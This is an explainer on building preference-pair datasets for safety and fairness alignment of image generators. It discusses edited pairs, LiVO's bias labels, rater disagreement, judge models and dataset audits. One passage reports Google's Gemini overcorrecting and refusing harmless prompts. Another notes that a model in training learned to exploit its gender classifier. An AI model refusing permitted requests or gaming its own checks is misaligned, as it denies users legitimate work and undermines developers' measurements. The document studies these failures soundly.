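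Each pair started with an unsafe image from an existing collection, along with a written reason why it was unsafe. GPT-4o used the reason, the policy and a caption to write a short edit instruction, and Flux Kontext carried it out four times with different seeds. GPT-4o then answered about five yes-or-no questions on each result. Some were about what should have changed, such as whether there was still blood on the face. Others were about what should have stayed the same, and in one case the answers showed that an edit had needlessly altered a flag. If all four edits failed, the program tried again with a new instruction, up to three times in total.

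Most edits failed. The questions eliminated 72% of them, and Helbling and colleagues rejected 23% of the rest by eye, leaving about 22 usable edits out of 100. Newer editors may well do better, but a developer who doesn't check the edits could fill a dataset with pairs in which the edited image still contains the violation or differs from the original in many other ways.

Helbling and colleagues edited unsafe images into safe ones, never the reverse, because this produced more realistic images. They reason that a safe image can become unsafe in many ways, while most unsafe images have a single offending feature. This direction also suits training a generator, because the violating image is then the model's unedited output, which is the behaviour the developer wants to suppress.

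Even a good editor faces the same trade-off as SDEdit's noise level, between making the requested edit and preserving the rest of the image. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) describes an editor, trained without before-and-after examples, that sometimes changes fine details or a person's identity. Penalizing visible differences from the original reduces these changes but often makes the requested edit worse.

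### The edited image always wins

In all these editing methods, the conforming image is the edited one, so any trace of editing predicts the label. Better editing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the editor smooths skin slightly each time, smoother skin identifies the conforming image in every pair, whereas the bright kitchen did so in 90 out of 100.

The risk is greater when the editor and the model in training are different generators. A pair might combine a bloody face by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a clean one by Flux Kontext. The model could then satisfy the label by imitating Flux Kontext's style, whether or not its images contain blood. SDEdit has an advantage here because the model edits its own images, so both images in a pair stay close to what it already produces. Patel and colleagues chose SDEdit partly for this reason. They mention *SafetyPairs* as an improved way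 to construct pairs, but don't use it.

SDEdit's conforming image has still gone through the denoiser one more time than its partner. A developer could remove most of this difference by noising the bloody face to the same level and denoising it under its original prompt, so that both images are edits. This takes extra computation and may change the bloody face slightly, but the extra pass would no longer affect only the conforming image.

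### When the violation is the whole picture

The argument that an unsafe picture has a single offending feature holds for blood on a face or a gun on a table, but not for a massacre or the zombie gamer from LiVO's prompts. For the zombie gamer, the developer has to decide what to put in the zombie's place.

SDEdit can replace the zombie with an ordinary man at the computer while keeping the pose and lighting. A friendly cartoon zombie is closer to the request but changes the style of the entire image, so there is no single minimal edit. Whichever replacement the developer picks, the model learns to make that substitution as well as to avoid the violation. After enough pairs with cartoons, it may generally produce cartoons when asked for frightening scenes.

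Patel and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to make a model forget objects such as a cassette player or a golf ball, which have no obvious counterpart in the way that a naked woman has a dressed one. They therefore left the conforming image out of the comparison and trained the model only to move away from the violating one. A separate term in the loss kept its predictions for other objects close to the original model's.

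Averaged over ten objects, a classifier recognised the target in 64% of the images before training and in none afterwards. Its accuracy on the other objects fell only from 62.2% to 60.9%. So training can remove a narrow concept without matched pairs, provided that other images show what to preserve. This is weaker evidence for horror than for a specific, named object such as a golf ball, because horror depends on a combination of lighting, faces and events that also occur in harmless pictures. Matched counterparts should help most with concepts like horror, but they are also hardest to make for them.

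### What can "same prompt" mean?

Both images in a pair can fully depict their shared prompt only if the prompt tends to cause the violation without asking for it.

One example prompt from Patel and colleagues is "a woman enraged, part by Jenny Saville, part by John Singer Sargent". The prompt doesn't mention nudity, but a model may draw a nude because Saville is known for them. A clothed, furious woman in the style of the two painters fulfils the request completely. For such prompts, the pair can be faithful in the strict sense, and a model that learns from it loses nothing the user asked for.

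A prompt for a naked woman leaves no such option, because the conforming image can keep the woman, the setting and the style but has to ignore the word "naked". The two images then share a prompt only in the sense that both are possible responses to it and the model should prefer one of them. Patel and colleagues generated the conforming image from a clean prompt, but their loss evaluates both images under the original one. Wang and colleagues likewise kept the original prompt in LiVO's toxicity records. The training therefore rewards the model for ignoring part of the prompt.

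When the prompt doesn't ask for the violation, a conforming image that leaves out anything in the prompt is a bad image. When the prompt does ask for it, the conforming image is expected to have a lower CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and a high score may mean the violation is still there. A dataset could list the words in the prompt that each conforming image is meant to leave out, so that developers can tell an intended omission from a careless one, such as a missing forest that the prompt asked for.

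If removing the violation would leave nothing recognisable, as with a prompt that consists of a single sexual act, an image pair is probably unsuitable. Any conforming image would be arbitrary, and a blank one would teach the model to produce blank images. A filter that declines the request before generation removes the need for a conforming image.

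## Can a single image violate a principle of equality?

A single picture of a male doctor doesn't violate the principle "gender equality should be ensured", but a thousand pictures of doctors without one woman may well do so. Inequality exists only in a collection of images, unlike blood or nudity, which a single image can show. More than two thirds of LiVO's samples nevertheless concern gender or racial equality, and their labels also apply to single images.

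Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, make the difficulty precise. Suppose that a model draws $k$ images for a prompt, and that we count how many groups appear at least once. If each image shows exactly one group, and group $d$ has probability $q_d$, the expected count is

$$\sum_d \left[1 - (1 - q_d)^k\right]$$

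With one image, the sum is always 1, because a portrait of a doctor shows one gender whatever the model usually draws. A model that draws 80% men therefore gets the same sum as one that draws 50%. A score for single images can favour one gender over the other, but it can't favour an equal split. With two images, the 80% model gets 0.96 + 0.36 = 1.32 and the 50% model gets 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. For any $k$ above 1, equal shares give the highest sum.

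### How LiVO labels a portrait

Wang and colleagues work around this by taking the label from a collection of images and attaching it to single ones:

1. They generate images for a prompt such as "A photo of a doctor" without naming a gender or race.
2. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies the people in these images.
3. If a group's share is below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of groups, images of that group count as conforming. All other groups count as violating.
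4. The images for the pairs come from a separate set, for which the prompt names a race and a gender, so that every group appears equally often.

If 80 of 100 doctors in the first set are men, every image of a female doctor in the second set is labeled conforming and every image of a male doctor is labeled violating. For nurses, the labels may be reversed. An ordinary portrait of a man in a white coat can thus be labeled violating in this half of the dataset simply because the model already generates many like it.

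In the separate set, the prompt determines which group each picture should show. This is a practical advantage because CLIP's mistakes then affect only the estimated shares, not single images. However, if a share is close to $1/N$, a mistake in estimating it can reverse every label for that prompt.

$N$ is 2 for gender and 5 for race, with the groups White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real categories are far more numerous and ambiguous, and say they simplified them because of the dataset's cost and size. There is no Middle Eastern category, so the rule can't detect if the model never draws a Middle Eastern doctor.

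The racial groups probably also explain why LiVO reuses some violating images. When one group dominates, there may be four conforming groups and only one violating group. The bias half has 104,900 images, about 200 per prompt. Since no conforming image appears in two samples, about 59,000 are conforming, leaving about 46,000 violating images to pair with them.

The rule also covers only one direction of a stereotype. It tests whether doctors are usually men, but not whether a prompt for a woman usually produces a nurse. Wang and colleagues describe this reverse direction and planned a template for it, but left it out because they had no classifier that could recognise careers or traits such as dishonesty from a picture.

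### A direction without a stopping point

The rule discards the size of the imbalance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model draws 80 men and 20 women for one occupation and 51 men and 49 women for another. Women are below 50% in both, so both get the same label. If training then multiplies the odds of drawing a woman by 4, the odds for the first occupation rise from 1:4 to 1:1, which is parity. For the second, they rise from 49:51 to 196:51, and about 79% of the images show women. An occupation that started with 95 men and 5 women would reach only about 17% women.

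The same amount of training is therefore too much for one occupation and too little for another. If an occupation has exactly 50 men and 50 women, neither group is below $1/N$, so there are no conforming images and no pairs. A split of 51 to 49 produces the full set of pairs.

In close cases, chance alone can decide which group the labels favor. If a model draws 55% men in the long run and the developer classifies 100 images, there is about a 13% chance that most of them will show women. The pairs would then train the model to draw even more men.

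With five groups, there may be no amount of training that produces equality. In this invented example, training makes each conforming group six times as likely relative to the violating one:

| Group | Original share | Label | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | Violating | 20% |
| Black | 15% | Conforming | 30% |
| Asian | 15% | Conforming | 30% |
| Indian | 5% | Conforming | 10% |
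| Latino | 5% | Conforming | 10% |

White people now have exactly the intended 20% share, but Black and Asian people have more, and Indian and Latino people still have half of it. More training would help Indian and Latino people only by pushing the other groups further from the target. The labels contain no comparison between a Black and an Indian doctor, because both count as conforming.

LiVO's loss stops rewarding further change once the denoising errors have moved by a fixed margin. This limits the damage, but the margin is the same for every prompt and is unrelated to the share of women or of any racial group.

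### Why the bias score can't detect overshoot

Wang and colleagues measure bias by the gap between the largest and smallest groups' shares, and by the distance between all the shares and a uniform distribution. Neither score depends on which group is larger, so an occupation with 80% men has the same 60-point gap as one with 80% women.

LiVO reduced the gender gap from 56 points to 34, a split of about 67 to 33. The remaining gap could come from occupations that still have too many men, occupations that now have too many women, or both. More training would help the first group of occupations and make the second worse.

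A developer can solve this by reporting the share of women for each prompt before and after training. This requires no extra classification, since the evaluation already classifies every image. A plot of those shares would show whether the occupations moved towards 50% or past it.

### Overcorrection and Gemini

The best-known case of overcorrection came from Google's Gemini app in February 2024, about three weeks after Google added a feature for generating images of people. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that Gemini produced racially diverse people when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and non-white figures when asked for the Founding Fathers of the United States. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Google paused the generation of people the day before it published an explanation.

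Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He wrote that the model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts.

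Raghavan doesn't say how Google tuned the feature, so the episode isn't evidence about preference pairs. But it shows that a rule that is sensible for "a doctor" can work badly for "a German soldier in 1943", and LiVO's data would do little to teach a model the difference. The bias prompts mention no historical period and never ask for a particular gender or race. The data therefore include no pair in which the image of a white veterinarian is preferred because the user asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples of a request that Gemini should simply fulfil.

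LiVO's search component adds no principle to a prompt that matches none, which Wang and colleagues present as protection against overcorrection. The safeguard is partial. It should work well on a prompt for a landscape, but the component would have to treat the German soldier as an exception, because a prompt that names an occupation normally calls for the equality principle.

It would be safer to put exceptions in the training data as well. For the prompt "a photo of a male doctor", for example, the picture of a man would be the conforming image and the picture of a woman the violating one. These records would be easy to make because the balanced set already contains both pictures. Historical prompts would need new images and someone who knows what people of the period looked like.

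### Would it help to compare sets of images?

If equality is a property of a set, a dataset could label sets of images instead of single images. For example, it could pair a set showing five men and five women with one showing eight men and two women, and label the balanced set as preferred.

With DPO, this doesn't solve the problem. The probability of drawing a set of independent images is the product of their individual probabilities, so the score of the set is the sum of the individual scores. If every man has the score $m$ and every woman the score $w$, the balanced set leads by

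$$(5m + 5w) - (8m + 2w) = 3(w - m)$$

The model can increase this lead without limit by making women more likely and men less likely, just as it can with single images. Adding comparisons in which the balanced set is preferred to one with two men and eight women doesn't help. The two kinds of comparison push the scores in opposite directions and cancel when $w = m$. DPO measures scores against the reference model, so equal scores mean the model has kept its original imbalance.

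LiVO does not measure how the model's images change during training. Its labels come from the original model and stay the same, even after the model draws women more than 50% of the time. The methods below generate new images during training and adjust to them.

### Matching a target distribution

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets the developer choose in advance what share of the images should show each gender or race. During training, the model generates a batch of images for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender or race of each person. The program then assigns each image a target group so that the batch matches the chosen shares with as little change as possible, and trains the model towards those targets.

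The program allows an inexact split. It calculates how often each image would have to belong to each group across many random batches that could come from the chosen distribution. It leaves images without a clear answer out of the loss.

A batch of ten images shows how this creates a stopping point. Suppose the batch has eight men and two women, the goal is 50% each, and the program ignores any image whose target has a probability below 80% (an invented threshold). The two men whom the classifier scores as least clearly male get the target "woman", with probabilities of 95% and 83%. The next man's probability is 62%, so the program leaves his image unchanged. If the batch has six men and four women, no image has to change, because a balanced model would often produce such a batch by chance.

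Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The average difference between the shares of men and women fell from 0.67 to 0.23. With 60 images per occupation, a perfectly balanced model would still score about 0.10 by chance, so the result is closer to parity than it looks. Like LiVO's score, this one has no sign, so it doesn't show whether men or women are overrepresented, but they also plot the shares for each occupation.

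The training also had side effects. Training for gender alone left the racial bias at about its old level, and training for race alone raised the gender bias from 0.67 to 0.74. Training for both reduced the gender bias to 0.16 and the racial bias to 0.09, but the average share of people classified as old fell from 20% to 15%. Evidently a model can become fairer in the attributes the developer measures while getting worse in another. This matters for LiVO because each of its records carries only one principle.

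Shen and colleagues then added age, with a target of 75% young and 25% old. They applied this target within each combination of gender and race because otherwise the model might have drawn only young white women and old Black men. The average share of old people reached 24.8%, although the share in individual occupations varied more.

The method depends on its classifier, which the model can learn to exploit. When Shen and colleagues trained the network that predicts the noise, the classifier assigned some faces the intended gender even though they still looked like the other gender to a person. They therefore recommend leaving that network unchanged and training the text encoder or a short addition to the prompt instead.

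### Rewarding an image for what the others lack

Onoda and colleagues use the count from the start of this section as a reward for reinforcement learning. The model generates several images for a prompt, and a frozen CLIP model scores each image for every group. An image gets credit for a group only if it shows that group more clearly than the other images it is compared with. In a set of eight images that are mostly of men, the only image of a woman therefore gets a large reward, and another image of a man gets almost none.

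The pressure fades as the model approaches equal shares. In the formula, a small increase in a group's share raises the expected count by $k(1-q_d)^{k-1}$ per unit of probability. With two images per set, this rate is 1.6 for women and 0.4 for men when men's share is 80%, and 1.02 and 0.98 when it is 51%. The rates are equal at 50%, and if women passed 50%, the rate would be higher for men.

The tests used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 200 occupations that were not in the training data. Onoda and colleagues used a score that is 1 when all five racial groups have equal shares and 0 when only one group appears. Based on labels from FairFace, a classifier not used in training, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.77. A version that rewarded each image separately reached only 0.52, as expected from the formula. A version that counted the images in each group reached 0.56, partly because that rule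 gives no credit to a group missing from the batch. Automatic measures of image quality stayed level or rose slightly. On the generator FLUX.1-dev, the score rose less, from 0.39 to 0.58.

These scores pool the images of all 200 occupations, so opposite imbalances can cancel out. A model that drew only male surgeons and only female nurses could appear perfectly balanced in gender. The results for single occupations are less impressive. A model that drew five racial groups equally often would show all five in 86% of 16-image batches. The original model showed all five groups for 9% of the occupations, and the trained model for 19%.

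A correction can also fail to carry over from one kind of prompt to another. Training FLUX.1-dev on neutral prompts about people didn't improve its gender balance on occupations, because the model started with opposite imbalances on the two kinds of prompt. Training on occupations did improve it. The same failure could happen with stored pairs if most of the occupations in the dataset lean towards men and the user asks for one that leans towards women.

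Neither method produces stored pairs, but a developer who wants stored pairs could still use the main idea. After each round of training, the program would generate new images without naming a group and apply the $1/N$ rule again. Occupations close to equal shares would drop out, and the labels would reverse for any that had overshot. The pairs would need no new pictures because the balanced set already contains every group.

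### Who chooses the target?

A better training method only brings the model closer to the shares someone has chosen. LiVO's principle requires "gender equality" but doesn't specify the shares, so the $1/N$ rule determines them.

Equal shares are easy to define for two genders, but for race they depend on the list of groups. LiVO treats White and Latino as two of its five groups, so together they get 40% of the images. Shen and colleagues put White, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one of four groups because their classifiers confused some of the finer categories, and that group gets 25%. A model could meet one definition and clearly fail the other.

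Real shares aren't necessarily more neutral, because they require a choice of country and year and would preserve some of the patterns that the principle is meant to correct. They also don't exist for many of LiVO's prompts. The bias half includes 244 positive and negative words, such as "successful" and "dishonest", and there are no official statistics on the gender of dishonest people. Shen and colleagues argue that absolute equality may not always be the best outcome, and their method accepts any target. Their 25% target for old people demonstrates this flexibility but doesn't establish what the share should be.

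A general target is wrong when the user names a group or the prompt refers to people whose appearance is documented. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that their uniform target suits prompts such as occupations but not prompts that imply a particular group. For a short prompt like "a photo of a doctor", equal shares are a reasonable default if each record in the dataset lists the groups and their intended shares. Users who disagree could then change the target and relabel the images.

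## Who decides whether an image violates the principle?

Under the principle "nudity is inappropriate", nearly everyone would call a pornographic photograph a violation. People would probably disagree about a Renaissance nude, a diagram for a breast examination or a woman breastfeeding on a park bench. A dataset needs some way to settle such cases before its pairs can be labeled. CoProV2 and the toxicity half of LiVO label each image by the prompt that produced it. Other datasets rely on the people the images concern, on simulated users, or on a judge model, which is a classifier or vision-language model that labels images in place of a person.

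### Agreement beyond chance

The share of images on which two raters agree can be misleading when most of the images are harmless. Suppose that two people rate the same 100 images and each calls 90 of them safe:

| | Second rater: safe | Second rater: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: safe | 85 | 5 |
| First rater: unsafe | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 images, but of the ten that the first rater calls unsafe, the second confirms only five. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

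$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90. The expected agreement $p_e$ is what the two raters would reach if each assigned the same number of each label at random, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If each rater had called half of the images safe, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

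A low kappa can mean that the raters were careless or that they disagree about what violates the principle. Better instructions and attention checks help with carelessness, but they can't make people agree on whether the image of the breastfeeding woman is a violation.

### LIVS and the people who use the spaces

*LIVS* is a dataset of pictures of streets, parks and squares. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) spent two years working on it with 30 community organisations in Montreal, and asked residents what makes a public space good before collecting any labels. Workshop participants produced 634 ideas and merged them into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. "Safety" here means freedom from crime and hazards in the street, not the absence of harmful content in the picture.

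Eighteen annotators then compared pairs of images from SDXL. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random, and for each criterion they moved a slider towards the better image or left it in the middle. The dataset contains 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 images. Unlike LiVO's labels, these are purely relative, so an image of an inaccessible square can be preferred if the other square is slightly less accessible.

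Mushkani and colleagues trained SDXL with DPO on 35,510 of the comparisons and used the other 2,200 to compare the trained model with the original. Annotators preferred the trained model about 700 times, preferred the original about 300 times, and chose neither about 1,100 times. (The rounded counts fall 100 short of the total.) The trained model therefore won about 70% of the decided comparisons, but about half of all comparisons had no winner. According to the instructions, a slider in the middle could mean that both images met the criterion equally well or that neither met it, so the neutral ratings don't show whether the images met the criterion.

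The improvement was clearest for comfort and invitingness, which also had the most decided labels in the training data. The trained model drew clearer walkways and more seating, but it didn't reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. In one published example, a version trained only on accessibility drew a shopping mall with more stairs than before.

The way Mushkani and colleagues combined the ratings may have contributed to this. DPO needs one winner per pair, so they took a majority vote across the three criteria. Suppose a well-lit plaza with benches and steps beats a plainer plaza with a ramp on safety and comfort but loses on accessibility. The plaza with steps wins the pair, and the label doesn't record that it was rated less accessible.

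The winner can also depend on which criteria the program happened to show. Suppose an annotator prefers the left image on four criteria and the right image on accessibility and inclusivity. There are 20 ways to choose three criteria from six, and four of them include both accessibility and inclusivity. The right image wins in those four cases, so the same person with the same opinions would produce the opposite label 20% of the time.

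Two annotators who joined late and missed the workshops showed no clear preference for either model, while most of the others favoured the trained one. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the workshops may have taught participants to notice features that other residents would overlook.

Most of the two years went into agreeing on what to ask, and the labelling itself was fairly quick. Mushkani and colleagues estimated about four hours for 750 comparisons. At that pace, getting one person's opinion on each of LiVO's 27,120 toxicity pairs would take about 145 hours, although gory images are much harder on annotators than images of parks.

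### How far do groups disagree about harmful images?

LIVS has too few annotators for a reliable comparison of groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents the DIVE dataset, which was designed for that purpose. The researchers recruited 637 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, spread evenly over 30 groups that combined two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 generated images, along with the prompts. For each image, they rated how harmful they found it and how harmful other people would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Every image received about 32 responses.

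Overall agreement was 0.24 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. This figure overstates disagreement about ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues chose contested ones. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures. Each already had six votes, one from the person who submitted it and five from raters trained in safety policy. In DIVE, 53% of the images had two to four "unsafe" votes, compared with 17% in the original collection.

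The groups differed, but not by much. The table shows how often a rater from the first group gave the higher score, with 50% meaning no difference:

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Ages 18–27 and ages 44 and over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The gaps shrink when people judge the harm to others. A developer who asks "is this harmful?" without saying to whom will therefore get some answers about harm to the rater and some about harm to other people.

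People within a group still disagreed widely. Among the combinations of age and ethnicity, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other most, at 0.33, and East Asian raters aged 44 and over agreed least, at 0.19. Age and ethnicity are therefore only weak predictors of how someone will rate a contested image.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters to see whether the choice of raters would change the final labels. Panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) of the 450 images in the bias category that panels of everyone else considered safe. The differences were mostly smaller for violent and sexual images, so using a narrow group of raters is probably less of a problem for a dataset about gore than for one about stereotypes. But DIVE's raters all spoke fluent English, lived in two countries and had at least some education beyond school.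 Raters from more countries could well disagree more.

### Sage and its simulated users

Sage tries to accommodate disagreement about which images violate the principle by giving each simulated user separate limits. For the same pair of images, the preferred one can be a calm street for one user and a riot for another.

Lei and colleagues had three experts check a sample of 300 image-text pairs. The experts judged whether the image from the unsafe prompt showed the harmful concept, and whether the rewritten prompt removed it and kept the rest of the scene. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.83), which is good evidence that the pairs contain what they should. It doesn't show that the users' limits are realistic, because no real person with a similar background reviewed those limits.

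To test the dataset, Lei and colleagues trained an add-on that feeds the user's profile into the image model. They tried it with five profiles, from permissive to strict, and measured the share of images that standard detectors flagged on Sage's harmful prompts:

| Model or user | Limits | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 50.5% | 58.0% |
| AlignGuard | The same for everyone | 43.0% | 46.5% |
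| Man, 35, hearing impairment | Bans only non-consensual content | 25.6% | 39.0% |
| Woman, 60, Christian, depression | Bans self-harm and sexuality | 22.3% | 32.9% |
| Man, 20, Christian, depression | Similar, but tolerates some violence | 21.5% | 29.1% |
| Man, 19, Buddhist, visual impairment | Bans hate, propaganda and violence | 20.0% | 15.8% |
| Girl, 5, intellectual disability | Bans all seven categories | 20.3% | 9.6% |

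Lei and colleagues emphasise how much the add-on removes for the strictest profile, but the permissive profile is more revealing. The 35-year-old man allows almost everything, yet on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the add-on halves his share of flagged images, leaving it only about five percentage points above the five-year-old girl's. Personalisation works better on SDXL, but he still gets a third fewer flagged images than with the original model. One possible reason is that the harmful image is labelled as preferred only when the prompt is unsafe and the user allows the concept, so the labels favour safe images overall.

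Another test counted an image as a pass if it contained nothing the user banned and still showed any allowed content the prompt requested. On SDXL, 68% of the images passed, compared with 57% for the best alternative, AlignGuard with prompts that a language model had rewritten for each user. For users who weren't in the training data, the figures were 65% and 54%. GPT-4.1-mini, which had also inferred the users' limits, judged the images. On 120 test cases, it agreed with the majority of three experts 84% of the time (kappa 0.72).

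### Do the profiles encode stereotypes?

GPT-4.1-mini predicted each user's limits from personal attributes, so its stereotypes can end up in Sage's labels. If it predicts that Christians object to sexual images, an image generator trained on the labels may not generate a classical nude for a Christian art historian. DIVE didn't record religion or health, but its results for age and ethnicity suggest that such predictions would often be wrong for individuals, even when the groups differ on average.

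Lei and colleagues acknowledge the risk of stereotyping and recommend that real systems rely on limits users set themselves. Their comparison partly supports this, since explicit lists of banned and allowed categories helped more than personal attributes did. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the original model passed 22% of the time. An add-on that received only the attributes passed 38% of the time, one that received only the lists 51%, and one that received both 64%.

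The further gain from 51% to 64% suggests that including the attributes also helps. But the judge model also saw the user's profile when deciding whether an image passed, so some of the gain may come from images that fit the judge's assumptions about, say, a 60-year-old Christian woman. A fairer test would let real users write their own lists and judge their own images.

### How well do judge models agree with people?

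Judge models are cheap enough to label every image in a dataset, but their accuracy varies a lot with the task. Helbling and colleagues gave vision-language models a written policy and one image at a time from their pairs of closely matched safe and unsafe images. No model got more than 76% right, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o got 63% right (a kappa of about 0.26) and recognised only 39% of the unsafe images. The most common mistake was to call both images in a pair safe.

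This is a serious weakness for checking conforming images. If an edit leaves some blood on a man's face, a judge with GPT-4o's error rate would accept the result as safe about 61% of the time. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Lei and colleagues report better results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model. They compared its verdicts with human judgement using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged images that are real violations with the share of real violations that the judge flags. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.94 on 700 images in common categories such as violence and 0.89 on 300 images in harder ones such as propaganda. An older pair of detectors scored 0.88 and 0.61 on the same two sets. But F1 doesn't correct for chance. If 80% of the 300 images were real violations, a judge that flagged every image would also score 0.89. Lei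 and colleagues don't report what share were violations.

Two tests show the same measurement problem, although their judges rated written answers about images, not the images themselves. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), GPT-5 and Qwen-Guard agreed with people about 93% of the time across ten languages. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), two judges had respectable F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 but a kappa of only 0.20 to 0.30. Giving them reference answers raised kappa to between 0.45 and 0.55, still well below the agreement between people. Kappa in *Lingua-SafetyBench* may be similarly modest, despite the 93% agreement, if most of the answers were safe.

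Some developers use several judges to reduce errors. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o label each image independently and kept only the images on which their labels agreed. This removes many accidental mistakes, but it also removes difficult images and can't catch errors that the two models share, which are a real possibility when both come from the same company.

### What confuses a judge model?

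*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why simply asking a model whether an image is safe works badly. Rules such as "should not depict sexual images" are vague, long rules are hard for models to apply, and models draw unsupported conclusions from other parts of the picture. One model wrongly concluded that an animal's throat was slit because there was blood on the ground and around its legs. Others assumed that a bare-chested person was also naked below the waist. A conforming image that shows a clean face above a bloodstained pavement could mislead a judge in the same way.

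The CLUE method has a language model rewrite vague rules until they are nearly objective. It then splits each rule into simple conditions. A rule against fatal injuries becomes three questions: whether a person or animal is visible, whether the body has visible, bloody injuries, and whether these injuries seem likely to cause imminent death. The image breaks the rule only if all the answers are yes.

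CLUE also corrects for the model's general reluctance to answer yes. It measures the probability of "yes" with the image and again without it. If the probability is 10% without the image and 40% with it, the image is evidence of a violation, even though "no" is still the likelier answer. CLUE then removes the central object from the image and measures again. If the probability barely falls, the background was probably what raised it. If the answer is still unclear, the model reasons through the question in writing.

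With the open model InternVL2-76B, CLUE classified 94.8% of images correctly as safe or unsafe. This figure measures how accurately it applies objective rules, which may differ from what people mean by the principle. An image of a man with blood running down his face from a small cut follows the rule against fatal injuries but violates the principle "bloody scenes are inappropriate". Another CLUE rule forbids legs spread more than 90 degrees. That angle is easy to measure, but the rule would also forbid an image of a gymnast doing the splits.

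Automatic classifiers and trained raters can miss harms that depend on cultural context. In DIVE, two classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, and the trained policy raters missed many bias images that the diverse raters considered harmful. All three called 307 of the 450 bias images safe. All three had lower error rates on sexual images, and LlavaGuard and the policy raters also had lower error rates on violent ones.

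Telling a judge whose perspective to take may help, but the evidence is weak. Rastogi and colleagues had a small Gemma model rate the images, and its ratings barely correlated with those of the human raters (0.02). When the prompt named a demographic group, the correlation rose to 0.23. However, that prompt also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, which the original prompt didn't, so the explanation of the scale alone may account for the improvement.

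A judge may flag legitimate art and medical images, but it is unclear how often. Lei and colleagues give the example of a medical teacher whose anatomical pictures a generic filter might block, but they don't measure how often this happens. DIVE includes sexual images with artistic themes, but Rastogi and colleagues report the classifiers' errors by type of violation, not by theme. A developer could measure the problem by running the judge on surgical photographs, anatomical drawings and paintings of nudes, but the principle would first have to specify whether these are allowed. If the principle is only "nudity is inappropriate", a judge that flags a Renaissance nude has applied it correctly.

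### Majority labels, individual labels and the user's own limits

A majority label is simple, and it loses no information when the violation is clear. When an image is contested, the label depends heavily on who happens to be on the panel. If 55% of people would call an image a violation, a panel of five will label it violating 59% of the time and conforming 41% of the time. In the finished dataset, this label looks the same as a unanimous one.

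Keeping every rater's label preserves the disagreement among raters and doesn't require a new training method. If 14 of 20 raters prefer the first image in a pair and six prefer the second, the pair can enter the training data 14 times with one label and six times with the reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit is then a score lead of $\log(14/6)$, or about 0.85, which gives the first image a 70% chance of being preferred. With a single majority label, a larger lead would always lower the loss. Mushkani and colleagues could have kept their split votes this way and entered each neutral rating once in each direction.

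A model trained on individual labels still learns one compromise for everybody if it doesn't know who is asking. The six raters in the minority would mostly get the image they rejected. Labels that depend on the user can serve both sides, as long as the limits come from the user's own settings. Individual labels are still useful because they show which concepts people disagree about, and therefore which settings to offer.

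A user's tolerance is a good reason to show a picture only if the user is the person it might harm. Someone who wants zombie pictures can accept the risk of a nightmare, but can't consent on behalf of a child in a sexual image or a woman whose face appears in a fake nude. For illegal content of this kind, the label should be the same for every user, because reversing it would train the model to produce that content. Lei and colleagues call for a fixed minimum that no user profile can override.

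Deciding what else belongs in that minimum is harder. Sage fixes the limits on illegal content, copyright infringement and political content, but lets users allow hate, harassment and propaganda. This seems partly backwards. A harassing image usually targets someone other than the user who requested it, while a general ban on political content would let the developer decide which political pictures anyone can make. A narrower minimum would cover illegal content and images that harm an identifiable person, and leave horror, gore and consensual adult nudity to the user's settings where the law allows them.

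## Which checks should a dataset pass before training?

DPO treats every label in the dataset as correct. If a record marks an image of a bloody warrior as the conforming one, training makes the model more likely to generate bloody warriors. No later step corrects the mistake, so the developer has to find such errors before training.

The audit below checks individual pairs first, because discarding some of them changes the balance of the categories. The limits are suggestions, not established standards.

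| Check | Error it catches | Stop the release if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both labels are right | Reversed pairs, and pairs in which both images or neither violate the principle | More than 12 of 400 random pairs are wrong | Published: a mathematical result and tests on language models |
| 2. Both images depict the prompt | Conforming images that leave out harmless parts of the request | Conforming images lack requested details clearly more often than violating ones | Reasonable practice |
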